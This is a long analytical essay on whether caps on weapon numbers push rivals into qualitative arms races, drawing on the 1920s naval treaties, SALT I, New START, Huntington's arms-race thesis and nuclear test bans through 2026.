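The best evidence that a cap redirects effort is that navies built the new ships to the exact maximum the treaty allowed. The United States also finished two battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, when the treaty would otherwise have obliged it to scrap them. Britain would have built some cruisers anyway, since it had long sea routes to protect and many ships worn out by the war.

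But the rivals competed in cruisers mainly by building more of them, because the treaty had fixed a cruiser's size and guns and left the quantity free. The 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay includes an editors' table of his arms races, based on the judgements of the political scientist Charles Fairbanks and others. It lists the Anglo-American naval race as both qualitative and quantitative until 1921 and as purely quantitative from 1922 to 1930. This is the reverse of what Huntington's rule would suggest, because the treaty mostly limited numbers, and the race that followed was in numbers it had not limited.

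The United States never built up to the levels the treaty permitted, and the CSBA paper suggests that the negotiations themselves encouraged this restraint. Congress withheld much of the money that the navy might have spent on permitted ships. The powers eventually dealt with the cruiser race by capping cruisers as well, in the London treaty of 1930.

### Launchers and warheads under SALT I

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but did not limit warheads. The table gives rounded American estimates of both. It counts launchers for land- and submarine-based missiles, and its warhead totals include bombs and missiles carried by bombers, which the agreement left out. Other warhead estimates differ by several hundred or even more than a thousand, depending on how many weapons the analyst assigns to each bomber and missile.

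| | 1970 | 1972 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,600–1,700 |
| American warheads | 4,000 | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 1,600–1,700 | 2,000 | 2,350 |
| Soviet warheads | 1,800 | 2,100–2,500 | 6,000 |

The number of Soviet launchers rose despite the freeze because it let the Soviet Union finish launchers already under construction and add submarine missiles as it retired older ones. The number of warheads grew much more. Between 1972 and 1980 the American total rose by about 60 per cent, and the Soviet total more than doubled.

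Most of the American increase came from two missiles. By 1978 the United States had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each. Together they carried about 5,500 more warheads than they would have with one separately aimed warhead per missile, and they required no additional launchers. SALT I did not count warheads, so the United States could use better missiles to add more of them, and the agreement led to growth in both quality and numbers. The warheads also became more accurate during the decade.

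Gray wrote in 1974 that the evidence so far suggested that SALT I had encouraged the technological arms race, though he admitted that the data were still missing. The American timing does not fit his claim for MIRVs, the most important improvement of the period. The United States began deploying them almost two years before the agreement, and by the late 1960s the navy already planned to convert 31 of its 41 missile submarines to Poseidon. On the figures above, the American total grew by about 850 warheads a year between 1970 and 1972 and by about 440 a year between 1972 and 1980. The slowdown mainly reflects the conversion schedule, so it does not show that the freeze restrained anybody. But the freeze cannot have started a programme that was already deploying missiles. The Soviet case is less clear because Soviet MIRV tests began only in 1973, after the freeze, although Soviet engineers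 had started designing the missiles by about 1970.

If SALT I did redirect effort, programmes that started or grew with the agreement should show it. Gray cites the three "assurances" that American military leaders attached to their support in 1972. In one, headed "Aggressive Improvements and Modernization Programs", they called for the greatest strategic capability possible within the limits of the two agreements, and for plans to add forces quickly if the agreements collapsed. In another, they called for vigorous research to maintain technological superiority. These assurances come close to a written policy of channelling. As part of a package of changes linked to SALT, Laird also asked Congress in June 1972 for about $20 million to begin work on a long-range cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that SALT I did not limit.

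Part of the pressure came from the negotiations, before any cap existed. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes Stuart Symington, a senator and the first secretary of the Air Force, who complained in early 1972 that the talks were being used "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Symington had hoped an agreement would let the country spend less.

But a government may also pursue talks because it wants new weapons. Perkovich notes that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to pay for them. In 1981 this consideration helped the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuade President Reagan to propose a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The CSBA paper similarly says that throughout the Cold War, arms control often approved, or provided a rationale for, programmes that both sides wanted for other reasons.

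### What the two sides built under New START

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could choose its own mix of forces. Article V permitted "modernization and replacement of strategic offensive arms", subject to the rest of the treaty.

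START I had been stricter about quality than New START. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, START I limited total throw-weight to 3,600 tonnes and set separate ceilings for warheads on heavy missiles and on mobile ones. New START dropped all three limits, which the report attributes partly to less concern about Cold War ideas of stability and partly to the United States' wish to keep flexibility over its own forces.

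Russia was already replacing its Soviet-era weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as of March 2026. The table combines that account with deployment dates and counts from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The information on what New START counted comes from the treaty's text and from *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* by Vaddi (2019), who had served on the American delegation to the treaty's consultative commission. The last row covers the three main American programmes.

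| System | Position in March 2026 | Did New START count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yars ICBM, up to three warheads | About 200 deployed, the first in 2010 | Yes |
| Bulava missile on Borei submarines | 128 launchers on eight submarines | Yes |
| Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at high speed on its way to the target | 12 deployed since 2019 on old SS-19 missiles | Yes, both missile and warhead |
| Sarmat heavy ICBM | Not in service; planned for 2018 | Yes, once deployed |
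| Modernized Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers | In service | Yes, as one warhead each |
| Kinzhal missile on the MiG-31 fighter | In service | No |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Tested, not believed operational | No |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Tested, not in service | No |
| American B-21 bomber, Columbia-class submarine and Sentinel ICBM | In development | Yes, once deployed |

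Most of the new Russian weapons that entered service thus fell under the caps. New START left out the Kinzhal missile carried by the MiG-31, which has a range of about 1,250 km. Vaddi argues that this was right because the combination is not a strategic weapon. If Russia put Kinzhal on the Backfire bomber, whose status SALT II had also left open, the combination might reach the United States. Article V of New START allowed either side to raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in the commission. American officials had told the Senate in 2010 that this meant a nuclear-armed weapon of strategic range that the treaty did not already cover. But the commission could add such a weapon only if both governments agreed.

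Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik are the two weapons that could have carried a nuclear warhead to the United States without counting toward New START's limits. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposal would have had a successor treaty count nuclear-powered torpedoes, such as Poseidon, as a new kind of weapon. Neither weapon entered service before New START expired, so the gap had little practical effect.

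Bomber upgrades opened a larger gap in the treaty's count, because each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Russian modernization raises the capacity of a Tu-95 from 6 cruise missiles to 14. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that Russia has upgraded about 25 of these aircraft, which would let them carry about 200 more missiles (25 × 8) while still counting as 25 warheads. Russia may not have built a warhead for every missile these bombers could carry, and it does not normally keep nuclear weapons on its bombers.

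Russia also seems to have loaded its new and old missiles below capacity to stay within the warhead cap. The same table gives an estimated five warheads on each SS-18 instead of ten, and four on each Bulava instead of six. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading warheads it already has in storage. Modernization under the cap therefore left Russia with missiles that could carry many more warheads if the cap ended.

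The United States was slower. Edelman, writing for CSBA in 2021, named the new ICBM, submarine and bomber as the main parts of its programme and saw their funding as a source of leverage in future negotiations. None of the three had entered service when New START expired. The existing weapons were ageing. The Minuteman III, which the new ICBM is to replace, first entered service in 1970.

### Did the caps cause the improvements?

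To judge whether a cap led a state to build better weapons, one has to guess what the state would have built without the treaty. One guide is the date when work on a weapon began. New START lists Yars and Bulava, under the names RS-24 and RSM-56, among the types that existed when the two presidents signed it in April 2010, so the treaty cannot have prompted those missiles. SALT I likewise cannot have prompted the American MIRV, which came before it. A cap might still make a government build more of an existing design or finish it sooner, but showing that would require the production plans from before the treaty and the numbers actually built.

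A cap on numbers pushes a state to improve its weapons only if it stops the state from adding more. In September 2022, in the last figures Russia released, it had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 below the limit of 700, so the launcher limit cannot be why it improved its missiles. But Russia also declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and Kristensen and colleagues report that the US State Department thought Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number during parts of 2024. If Russia could not deploy another warhead, it had reason to make each existing one more likely to get through, as Avangard does.

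The available evidence mostly suggests that Russia had motives other than the caps on numbers. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russian modernization to the wish for parity with the United States and for prestige, to weakness in conventional forces, and to a long-held fear that American missile defences might stop a Russian retaliatory strike. Vaddi also traces Avangard to American missile defence after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. If they are right, the end of that treaty did more to produce Avangard than the caps did. The evidence is limited, since few Russian records on these decisions are open and governments tend to describe their own weapons as responses to another country's.

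A state does not need a cap to improve its weapons. China has never accepted a limit on its long-range missiles, yet over the same years it developed submarine-launched missiles and MIRVs, and later gliders, as the CSBA paper describes. It has also begun building large fields of new silos. China is an imperfect comparison, because it started far behind and had more to copy.

Russia's own shorter-range nuclear weapons are a closer test. New START did not limit them, so under a simple version of channelling, effort should have spilled over into them. In 2020 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted that Russia's stockpile would grow significantly, mainly in this category. Kristensen and colleagues find no such growth by March 2026 and estimate about 1,800 warheads. American estimates fell from 2,000–4,000 some fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000, though part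 of the fall may come from better information. Russia did field new types of launcher, including the Oreshnik missile, so these weapons improved too, although no treaty had limited them since the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

The most direct evidence would be year-by-year spending on the capped weapon and its permitted alternatives, before and after the agreement, with records of why officials moved the money. If total spending stayed level and the savings went to new programmes, that would be channelling, unless those programmes followed plans made before the treaty. Gray complained in 1974 that nobody had written a case study of how the Soviet-American arms race worked. The Pentagon later commissioned a history of about a thousand pages, which the CSBA paper cites for its attention to bureaucratic causes, but the history stops in 1972, the year the first cap began.

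In the available evidence, the cruisers and converted carriers of the 1920s are the clearest examples of caps redirecting effort. For SALT I, the military assurances and the 1972 cruise missile request show a deliberate turn towards what the agreement allowed, but on a smaller scale than the MIRV programmes already under way. It is hard to identify any weapon that New START's caps produced, although they probably influenced how many warheads Russia put on each missile. A cap on numbers alone at least lets weapons keep improving, and it can make those improvements more valuable.

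The end of New START may provide another test. If the caps were limiting Russia's numbers, Russia should now put some effort back into numbers. Kristensen and colleagues expect that Russia could load its bombers within hours or days and its submarines over several months, while changing the loads on ICBMs could take years. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe the limits for another year, and the United States had not responded when the treaty expired. A State Department official then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Russia said it would keep to the caps for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

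Even a sudden increase would be hard to interpret, because the war in Ukraine has changed both Russia's production and its aims. The share of Soviet-era ICBMs that Russia claims to have replaced has stayed at about 90 per cent since 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the war has taken factory capacity from the missile programme. In May 2026 the Sarmat missile made its first known successful flight since 2022, three months after the treaty that would have counted it expired.

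## Whether races in quality are more or less dangerous than races in numbers

If a cap on numbers pushes rivals into improving their weapons, the cap's effect on the risk of war depends on which kind of race is more dangerous. Huntington thought races in numbers were more dangerous, so he welcomed the shift to quality. Many later writers on nuclear weapons disagreed, because the missiles they feared most came from new technology.

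### Huntington's case for the race in quality

Huntington compared a race in numbers to a marathon with no fixed distance. The richer or more determined state pulls ahead, and its rival can rarely catch up, because a lead in numbers takes years of money and work to build. The race ends when one or both sides are exhausted, or when the state falling behind decides to fight while it still has a chance. He compared a race in quality to a series of sprints, each from a new starting line. A new type of weapon makes the old ones less valuable, so a lead in the old ones counts for less and the rivals start again nearly level. Huntington concluded that the faster weapons change, the closer the two sides stay to equality, and he thought equality made war less likely.

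His main example was the Anglo-French naval race. In 1852 Britain had 73 large sailing warships and France had 45. By 1858 each navy had 29 of the new steam-powered warships. France then turned to ironclads, and by May 1861 it had built or begun fifteen to Britain's seven. In February 1863 each navy had four ready for battle, though the French ships carried more guns. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads and France thirteen, close to the old ratio of three to two.

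The second example is the *Dreadnought*, a British battleship whose main guns were all of the largest size. It made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older kind and Germany had 26, or 41 per cent of the British number. In the new class, Germany had authorised nine ships to Britain's twelve. German strength in these ships, counting battlecruisers, peaked in 1911 at 64 per cent of British strength. In 1912 Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the German naval programme, accepted a ratio of ten German capital ships to sixteen British.

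In both examples innovation narrowed the gap for some years, as Huntington said, but it did not produce lasting equality. Britain used its greater industry and wealth to regain its lead in the new ships. Huntington also thought war was more likely just before superiority passed from one side to the other, and innovation can create such moments. From 1860 to 1865 France had parity or superiority in ironclads. Huntington himself reported that the British public went through invasion panics in 1851–53 and 1859–61, during a race that he expected to leave the public calm.

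Huntington expected such moments to be short because rivals usually innovate at about the same time. Before 1914 private arms firms sold their latest designs to any government that would pay. Governments later did more of the research in secret, but the Soviet atomic bomb still came only four years after the American one. Huntington thought even that delay was unusual, because the United States had built its bomb for a war against other enemies. A new weapon also takes years to build in quantity, which gives a rival time to start its own programme. The delay was no shorter by the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about four years after the United States.

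He also argues that a race in numbers places a heavier burden on each country, because the armed forces take a growing share of people and money from civilian life. To win consent, governments stir up hostility towards the rival, which they then find hard to calm. Eventually the public may prefer the risks of war to the burden of continuing the race. In a race in quality, new weapons replace old ones, and most of the work falls to scientists and specialised firms.

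Huntington supported this with British naval budgets. Spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It also fell by about 9 per cent, from £35.5 million in 1903–04, before the *Dreadnought*, to £32.2 million in 1908–09. Spending on shipbuilding and repairs fell by about 17 per cent over the same period.

The choice of years helps his argument. The first series starts during an invasion panic, when spending was probably high. The second stops just before Britain authorised its four extra battleships in 1909.

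Huntington accepted that costs rise when a state has to keep both old and new weapons, and a rival can try to force this on it. The editors of the 1987 reprint quote Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's Secretary of Defense, who wanted the race in quality to burden the Soviet Union. He said that bombers that radar could hardly detect would force it to make "an enormous investment in new defensive systems". It would also have to keep its existing air defences, because the United States would still have older bombers and cruise missiles.

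### Twelve finished races

The reprint's table of thirteen races lists how each race ended, along with the judgements of Fairbanks and others on numbers and quality. Huntington did not make those judgements explicitly. The thirteenth race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on in 1987. The other twelve are below.

| Race | Years | Qualitative element | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
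| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | None | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | None | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | None | First World War |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | None | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | None | Second World War |
| United States and Japan, naval | 1934–1941 | None | Second World War |
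| France and Britain, naval | 1840–1866 | Steamships and ironclads | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Yes | Arms control |
| Britain and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Size and strength of Dreadnoughts | Petered out |
| Britain and United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Until 1921 | Arms control |
| Japan and United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Yes | Arms control |
| Germany and Britain, air | 1934–1939 | Monoplanes in place of biplanes | Second World War |

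Four of the six races in numbers alone ended in war, against one of the six with a qualitative element. Huntington predicted a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Five wars can fall among twelve races in 792 ways, and in 96 of those at least four fall among the six races in numbers, a probability of about 0.12. This is a one-sided Fisher test, for which statisticians usually look for a result below 0.05.

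With so few races, one or two debatable judgements change the result a great deal.

| Change to the table | Races in numbers alone that ended in war | Races with a qualitative element that ended in war | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.12 |
| Add the Soviet-American race as qualitative and peaceful | 4 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 0.09 |
| Count the Anglo-German naval race as ending in war | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.28 |
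| Count the two land races of the 1930s as partly qualitative | 2 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.58 |
| Leave out the four races that began in 1934 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.38 |

Each change is defensible. The Soviet-American race, which the editors called basically qualitative, ended in 1991 without a war. Britain and Germany went to war two years after their naval race is supposed to have petered out. The German army acquired tanks in the 1930s in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, so its rearmament involved quality as well as numbers. The four races that began in 1934 all led into the same world war, so they are hardly four independent pieces of evidence.

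Anyone who classifies a race decades later knows whether it ended in war, and may pay more attention to the number of weapons if it did. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, thought that nobody had solved the more basic problem of deciding what counts as an arms race. He wrote that states naturally arm against each other when they expect they might fight, so some races will come before wars even if they do nothing to cause them.

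The expectation of war may also cause races in numbers. The editors of the reprint suggest that a government expecting war soon wants more of the weapons it already has, since a new design would arrive too late, while a government expecting years of peace has time for long research. Huntington came close to this view when he wrote that a state that stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons would probably be planning a war. If he was right, a cap on numbers would not remove the intention to fight, but a sudden breach of the cap would give the other side some warning.

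Huntington also claimed that war is more likely early in a race. All five races that ended in war lasted seven years or less, and only one of the other seven was that short. But a war ends the race that precedes it, so races that lead to war will tend to be short whatever caused the war.

### A test on the Soviet-American race

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the National War College, Colonel Richard Jennings (1974) tested Huntington's thesis against the superpower rivalry. He complained that writers seldom defined an arms race precisely enough to measure one.

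For a race in numbers, he required armaments to grow by at least 5 per cent a year on average for at least three years. The rival had to respond within a year plus the time needed to develop the weapons, and public fear had to rise. For a race in quality, he required new weapons to make their predecessors obsolete every five years on average. He estimated that such changes had come every ten or twenty years before the Second World War.

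Jennings then charted military spending, troops, nuclear weapons and American opinion polls from 1945 to 1973, leaving out half the extra American forces raised for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He found an intense race in numbers between 1949 and 1953, and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. He also counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in those 28 years, which met his standard for a race in quality.

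Over the same years the rivalry became less tense. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 per cent in 1954 to 34 per cent in 1973. The share who thought a peaceful settlement with the Russians impossible fell from more than half in 1960 to between 11 and 38 per cent in the early 1970s. After the mid-1950s the armed forces also took a smaller share of each country's people and output. Jennings concluded that the move from numbers to quality had come with greater stability, and that the evidence gave Huntington qualified support.

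Jennings himself made the main qualification, that Soviet leaders might have been more cautious because each country could by then destroy the other in retaliation, or because they had a hostile China on their border. No war between the superpowers followed either kind of race, so the case cannot show which kind leads to war. Jennings also made rising fear part of his definition of a race in numbers, so it is not surprising that he found the two together. He had no Soviet polls and relied on Western estimates of Soviet forces.

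The count of six changes includes the first bombers with atomic bombs. The later generations he lists run from hydrogen bombs and jets to three generations of missiles. If the first atomic bombers are treated as the starting point, there were five changes, or one every 5.6 years, and the rivalry narrowly fails his test.

MIRVs did not fit either category well. Jennings called them mainly a qualitative step, because they made earlier missiles obsolete, but he also warned that the extra warheads were destabilizing. He expected a race in quality to trouble the public less than its leaders, who would have to worry constantly about whether more accurate warheads could destroy their land-based missiles.

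### Equal forces that reward striking first

Huntington assumed that equal forces discourage war. The assumption is reasonable for fleets at sea, but nuclear strategists object that it can fail for missiles able to destroy each other in their silos.

Suppose each missile carries *m* warheads, aimed at different silos, and each warhead has a probability *P* of destroying its target. One missile destroys *mP* enemy missiles on average. With a single warhead, *mP* cannot be more than one, so an attacker uses at least as many missiles as it destroys, but *mP* can be well above one if each missile carries several accurate warheads.

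In a hypothetical example, each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and *P* is 0.76, the kill probability calculated earlier for a halved CEP.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 500 | 250 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 380 | 570 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 500 | 750 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 620 | 430 |

The attacker ends up weaker than its victim if each missile carries one warhead, but much stronger if each carries three. Because the forces are equal, the other side could have gained as much by firing first. Doubling the number of single-warhead missiles on both sides would not create this temptation. Even with MIRVs, an attacker would have to fear retaliation from submarines, or from silo-based missiles launched before the warheads arrived. But a government that relies on launching in time has only minutes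 to decide whether an alarm is real.

New technology had shortened that time. Bombers of the 1950s flew at about 500 miles an hour and long-range missiles at about 13,000. The flight time for 6,000 miles fell from twelve hours to less than half an hour, and no one can call back a missile after launch. The 1987 reprint's editors thought short warning, and the difficulty of controlling forces in a crisis, could start a war that neither side wanted. Huntington's argument does not deal with this danger. He discussed wars that governments choose because of the balance of forces, the strain of an arms race or public pressure.

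A race in quality also makes governments plan for weapons that may never exist. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, described an example in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He was commenting on *Rivals, But No "Race"*, in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that the United States was in an arms race. Nitze recalled that in the early 1960s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none that were clearly short-range. Those forecasts were one reason for the American MIRV programme.

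Nitze did not think the analysts were foolish. The Soviet Union had tested a system against both aircraft and missiles, and he believed the Soviets gave up the missile role because the system could not have stopped large numbers of MIRVs. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because the American response worked. But the United States kept its MIRVs after the threat they were meant to overcome disappeared, and the Soviet Union then built its own.

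### Wohlstetter's figures

Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that new technology had made nuclear forces more expensive, more destructive, more vulnerable and harder to control, comparing it with American figures since the 1950s. He argued that better weapons do more for each dollar, so a government can answer a threat by improving its forces instead of enlarging them. He cited Huntington's essay as one of the few serious studies of arms races.

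| American strategic forces | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, in 1974 dollars | Over $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 | $6.8 billion in 1974 |
| Total explosive yield, offence and defence | Peak at 2.5 times the 1972 level | About the 1955 level in 1972 |
| Area that offensive warheads could wreck | Nearly twice the 1972 level in 1960 | About the 1956 level in 1972 |
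| Number of offensive warheads | Two-thirds of the 1972 level in 1958–60 | Up by about half in 1972 |
| Average yield of offensive warheads | 4.5 times the 1972 level in 1958–60 | Down by more than three-quarters in 1972 |

The area in the third row grows only with the two-thirds power of a bomb's yield, because a large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground close to the target. If all the warheads at a given time were the same size, 1.5 times as many warheads, each with 1/4.5 of the earlier yield, would wreck 1.5 × (1/4.5)^(2/3), or about 0.55, of the earlier area, which is close to the fall Wohlstetter reported.

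Spending fell because the United States retired old weapons as new ones arrived. It withdrew nearly 1,500 medium bombers of one type and about 850 tanker aircraft, and cut its air defences from more than 8,000 aircraft and missile launchers in 1959 to less than a seventh of that number in 1972. Wohlstetter said critics had noticed each new system but not the retirement of old ones.

Wohlstetter also argued that the forces had become safer. In the mid-1950s American bombers stood at a few unprotected bases. By the 1970s many missiles were in submarines or hardened silos, and electronic locks prevented local crews from arming some weapons without a release from a distant command centre. He argued that no single characteristic, such as speed or accuracy, makes a weapon destabilizing on its own. Missiles had seemed dangerous because they were fast, but a government whose missiles can survive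 an attack does not need to answer an alarm within minutes.

He also did not accept Huntington's suggestion that governments build whatever engineers make possible. The United States had spent ten years on a nuclear-powered aircraft and nine on the XB-70 bomber, and then cancelled both.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that innovation must raise spending, at least in the United States. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily over the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. The figures are weaker evidence about the risk of war. They stop in the early 1970s, before the United States had finished fitting MIRVs, and the number of American warheads kept rising after that.

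The area that warheads can wreck is also a poor guide to their ability to destroy silos. Greater accuracy can make up for lower yield, so the area wrecked can shrink while the threat to the other side's missiles grows. In the mid-1950s American planners expected half of their ICBM warheads to land outside a circle of 28 to 80 square miles. By 1974 Wohlstetter put the area of that circle at tenths of a square mile, and expected it to fall to hundredths soon. Greater accuracy was an improvement for cities near a target, but it made missiles in silos less safe.

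Wohlstetter and his critics also disagreed about worst-case planning. He had collected 51 forecasts by American defence secretaries of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. In 49 cases, it eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that these forecasts counted only missiles and bombers. They argued that officials had exaggerated Soviet accuracy, MIRVs and missile defences, and had used those estimates to justify new American weapons. In 1970 Defense Secretary Laird said the Soviet Union might have MIRVs by the middle of 1971, two years before it first tested one.

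Both sides could be right. American officials mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and in these cases they overestimated how good its weapons would be. Halperin and Stone added that Washington had been slow to expect major advances such as the first Soviet atomic bomb and the first satellite. Forecasts of quality therefore went wrong in both directions, and a government that has been surprised before has more reason to assume the worst.

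### Arming that suits a state's situation

The political scientist Charles Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, instead divides arms races by whether a military buildup is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, the state should arm even though this might provoke a war, because its other options are worse. If it is not, arming reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely, and Glaser calls it suboptimal.

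In his university's magazine, GW Research (2012), Glaser writes that a state's situation depends partly on its power compared with its rival's, meaning the resources it can turn into military forces. It also depends on how easily the state can defend itself. Distance makes defense easier, especially across water, and so do nuclear weapons, because a state that can retaliate may deter a much richer one. The rival's motives matter as well. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, writes that the usual answer to a greedy state is to deter it. But if the rival is arming out of fear, a buildup may frighten it further, which scholars call the security dilemma.

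Judged this way, buildups of the same kind can have opposite results. The German navy before 1914 grew mainly by adding ships. Tirpitz hoped Britain would avoid a war that might leave its fleet too weak to face France and Russia. Instead Britain settled its differences with both, and Germany, which already faced strong armies on two borders, gained another enemy. Britain's race with France in the 1840s and its later buildup against the German fleet were also partly races in numbers, but Britain was an island that depended on its navy, so it had much better reason to build than Germany did.

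The *Dreadnought* seems to have suited Britain's situation too. It reduced the value of Britain's large lead in older battleships, but other navies were already considering similar ships, and the United States had authorised two in March 1905. By building first, Britain stayed ahead in the new class. Putting missiles in submarines suited both superpowers because it protected their ability to retaliate.

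MIRVs are harder to judge. The editors of the 1987 reprint thought the United States should have followed the Royal Navy's older rule of not being the first to make its own ships obsolete, because the Soviet Union was bound to copy MIRVs and threaten American silos with them. Jennings thought the Soviet Union would probably have developed them soon anyway. If he was right, American restraint would have gained little without a ban, which the two sides failed to agree on in 1970.

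Contrary to Huntington's view, caps on numbers therefore do not always push rivals towards a safer race. The effect depends on which improvements the rivals choose. Under SALT I, the superpowers could make their submarines harder to find, which made a surprise attack less attractive, but they could also put more accurate MIRVs in their silos, which made it more attractive.

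## When limits on quality have held

Governments have occasionally managed to limit improvements in weapons. They agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, all nuclear tests in 1996 and blinding laser weapons in 1995. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1979 to count every missile of a type tested with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) as carrying them, and in 1987 to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles.

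| Agreement | What it limited | How rivals checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air sampling, satellites, seismometers | In force since 1963 |
| SALT II type rule, 1979 | Missiles able to carry MIRVs | Observation of flight tests | Broadly observed until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites throughout | 1988 to 2019 |
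| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | No checks | In force since 1998 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force, though most states comply |

### Banning the test instead of the improvement

A modern nuclear warhead works in two stages. Chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium until a fission chain reaction starts, and radiation from that explosion compresses and ignites a second, larger stage. If the first stage yields too little, the second may fail. Designers predict the result with computer models, but they need data from real explosions to check the models. A test ban therefore limits quality without requiring anyone to agree on what makes one warhead better than another, because designers who depart far from a tested design cannot be sure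 that the new one will work.

Weapon designers can still do a good deal without nuclear tests. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design, which was simple enough to trust. Laboratories can also carry out subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers can replace any part outside the nuclear explosive itself. The American B61-12 bomb combines nuclear components from an older bomb with a new guided tail. Its maximum yield is reportedly about 50 kilotons, against about 360 for the most powerful bomb it replaces. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, so the new bomb has to land about twice as close to destroy the same target (7.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.9). The tail, which the test ban does not restrict, is meant to provide that accuracy.

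The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by groups that support the treaty, credits the test ban with impeding more advanced warhead designs. This is most plausible for states that have conducted few tests. The United States conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests, while China has declared 45, so a ban preserves an American lead in knowledge. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, an article for Defense News, reported that specialists thought new American tests would lead other countries to test too and help them catch up.

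### What the testing states had finished first

The 1963 treaty restrained the superpowers' warhead designers very little, because it let them test underground. According to Floyd (2026), the Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk between 1949 and 1989, about 340 of them underground. The treaty did prevent tests of how nuclear explosions in space would affect missiles and radars, which mattered for missile defence. It also made very large weapons harder to test. The Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton device in the air in 1961, while the largest American underground test, in Alaska in 1971, was just under five megatons.

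Hedley Bull noticed in 1959 that further tests would soon bring both sides smaller military gains. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff also demanded safeguards in return for their support, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and well-funded laboratories. Their successors made similar demands over SALT I.

The timing was similar in the 1990s. France held its last tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996, two months before the CTBT opened for signature. President Clinton paired American support for the treaty with a large programme of simulation and laboratory experiments to maintain existing warheads. The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in 1999.

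The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a summary of the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, including only 35 of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Even so, only North Korea has announced a nuclear test this century, most recently in 2017.

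### The moratorium in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether he meant explosions. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

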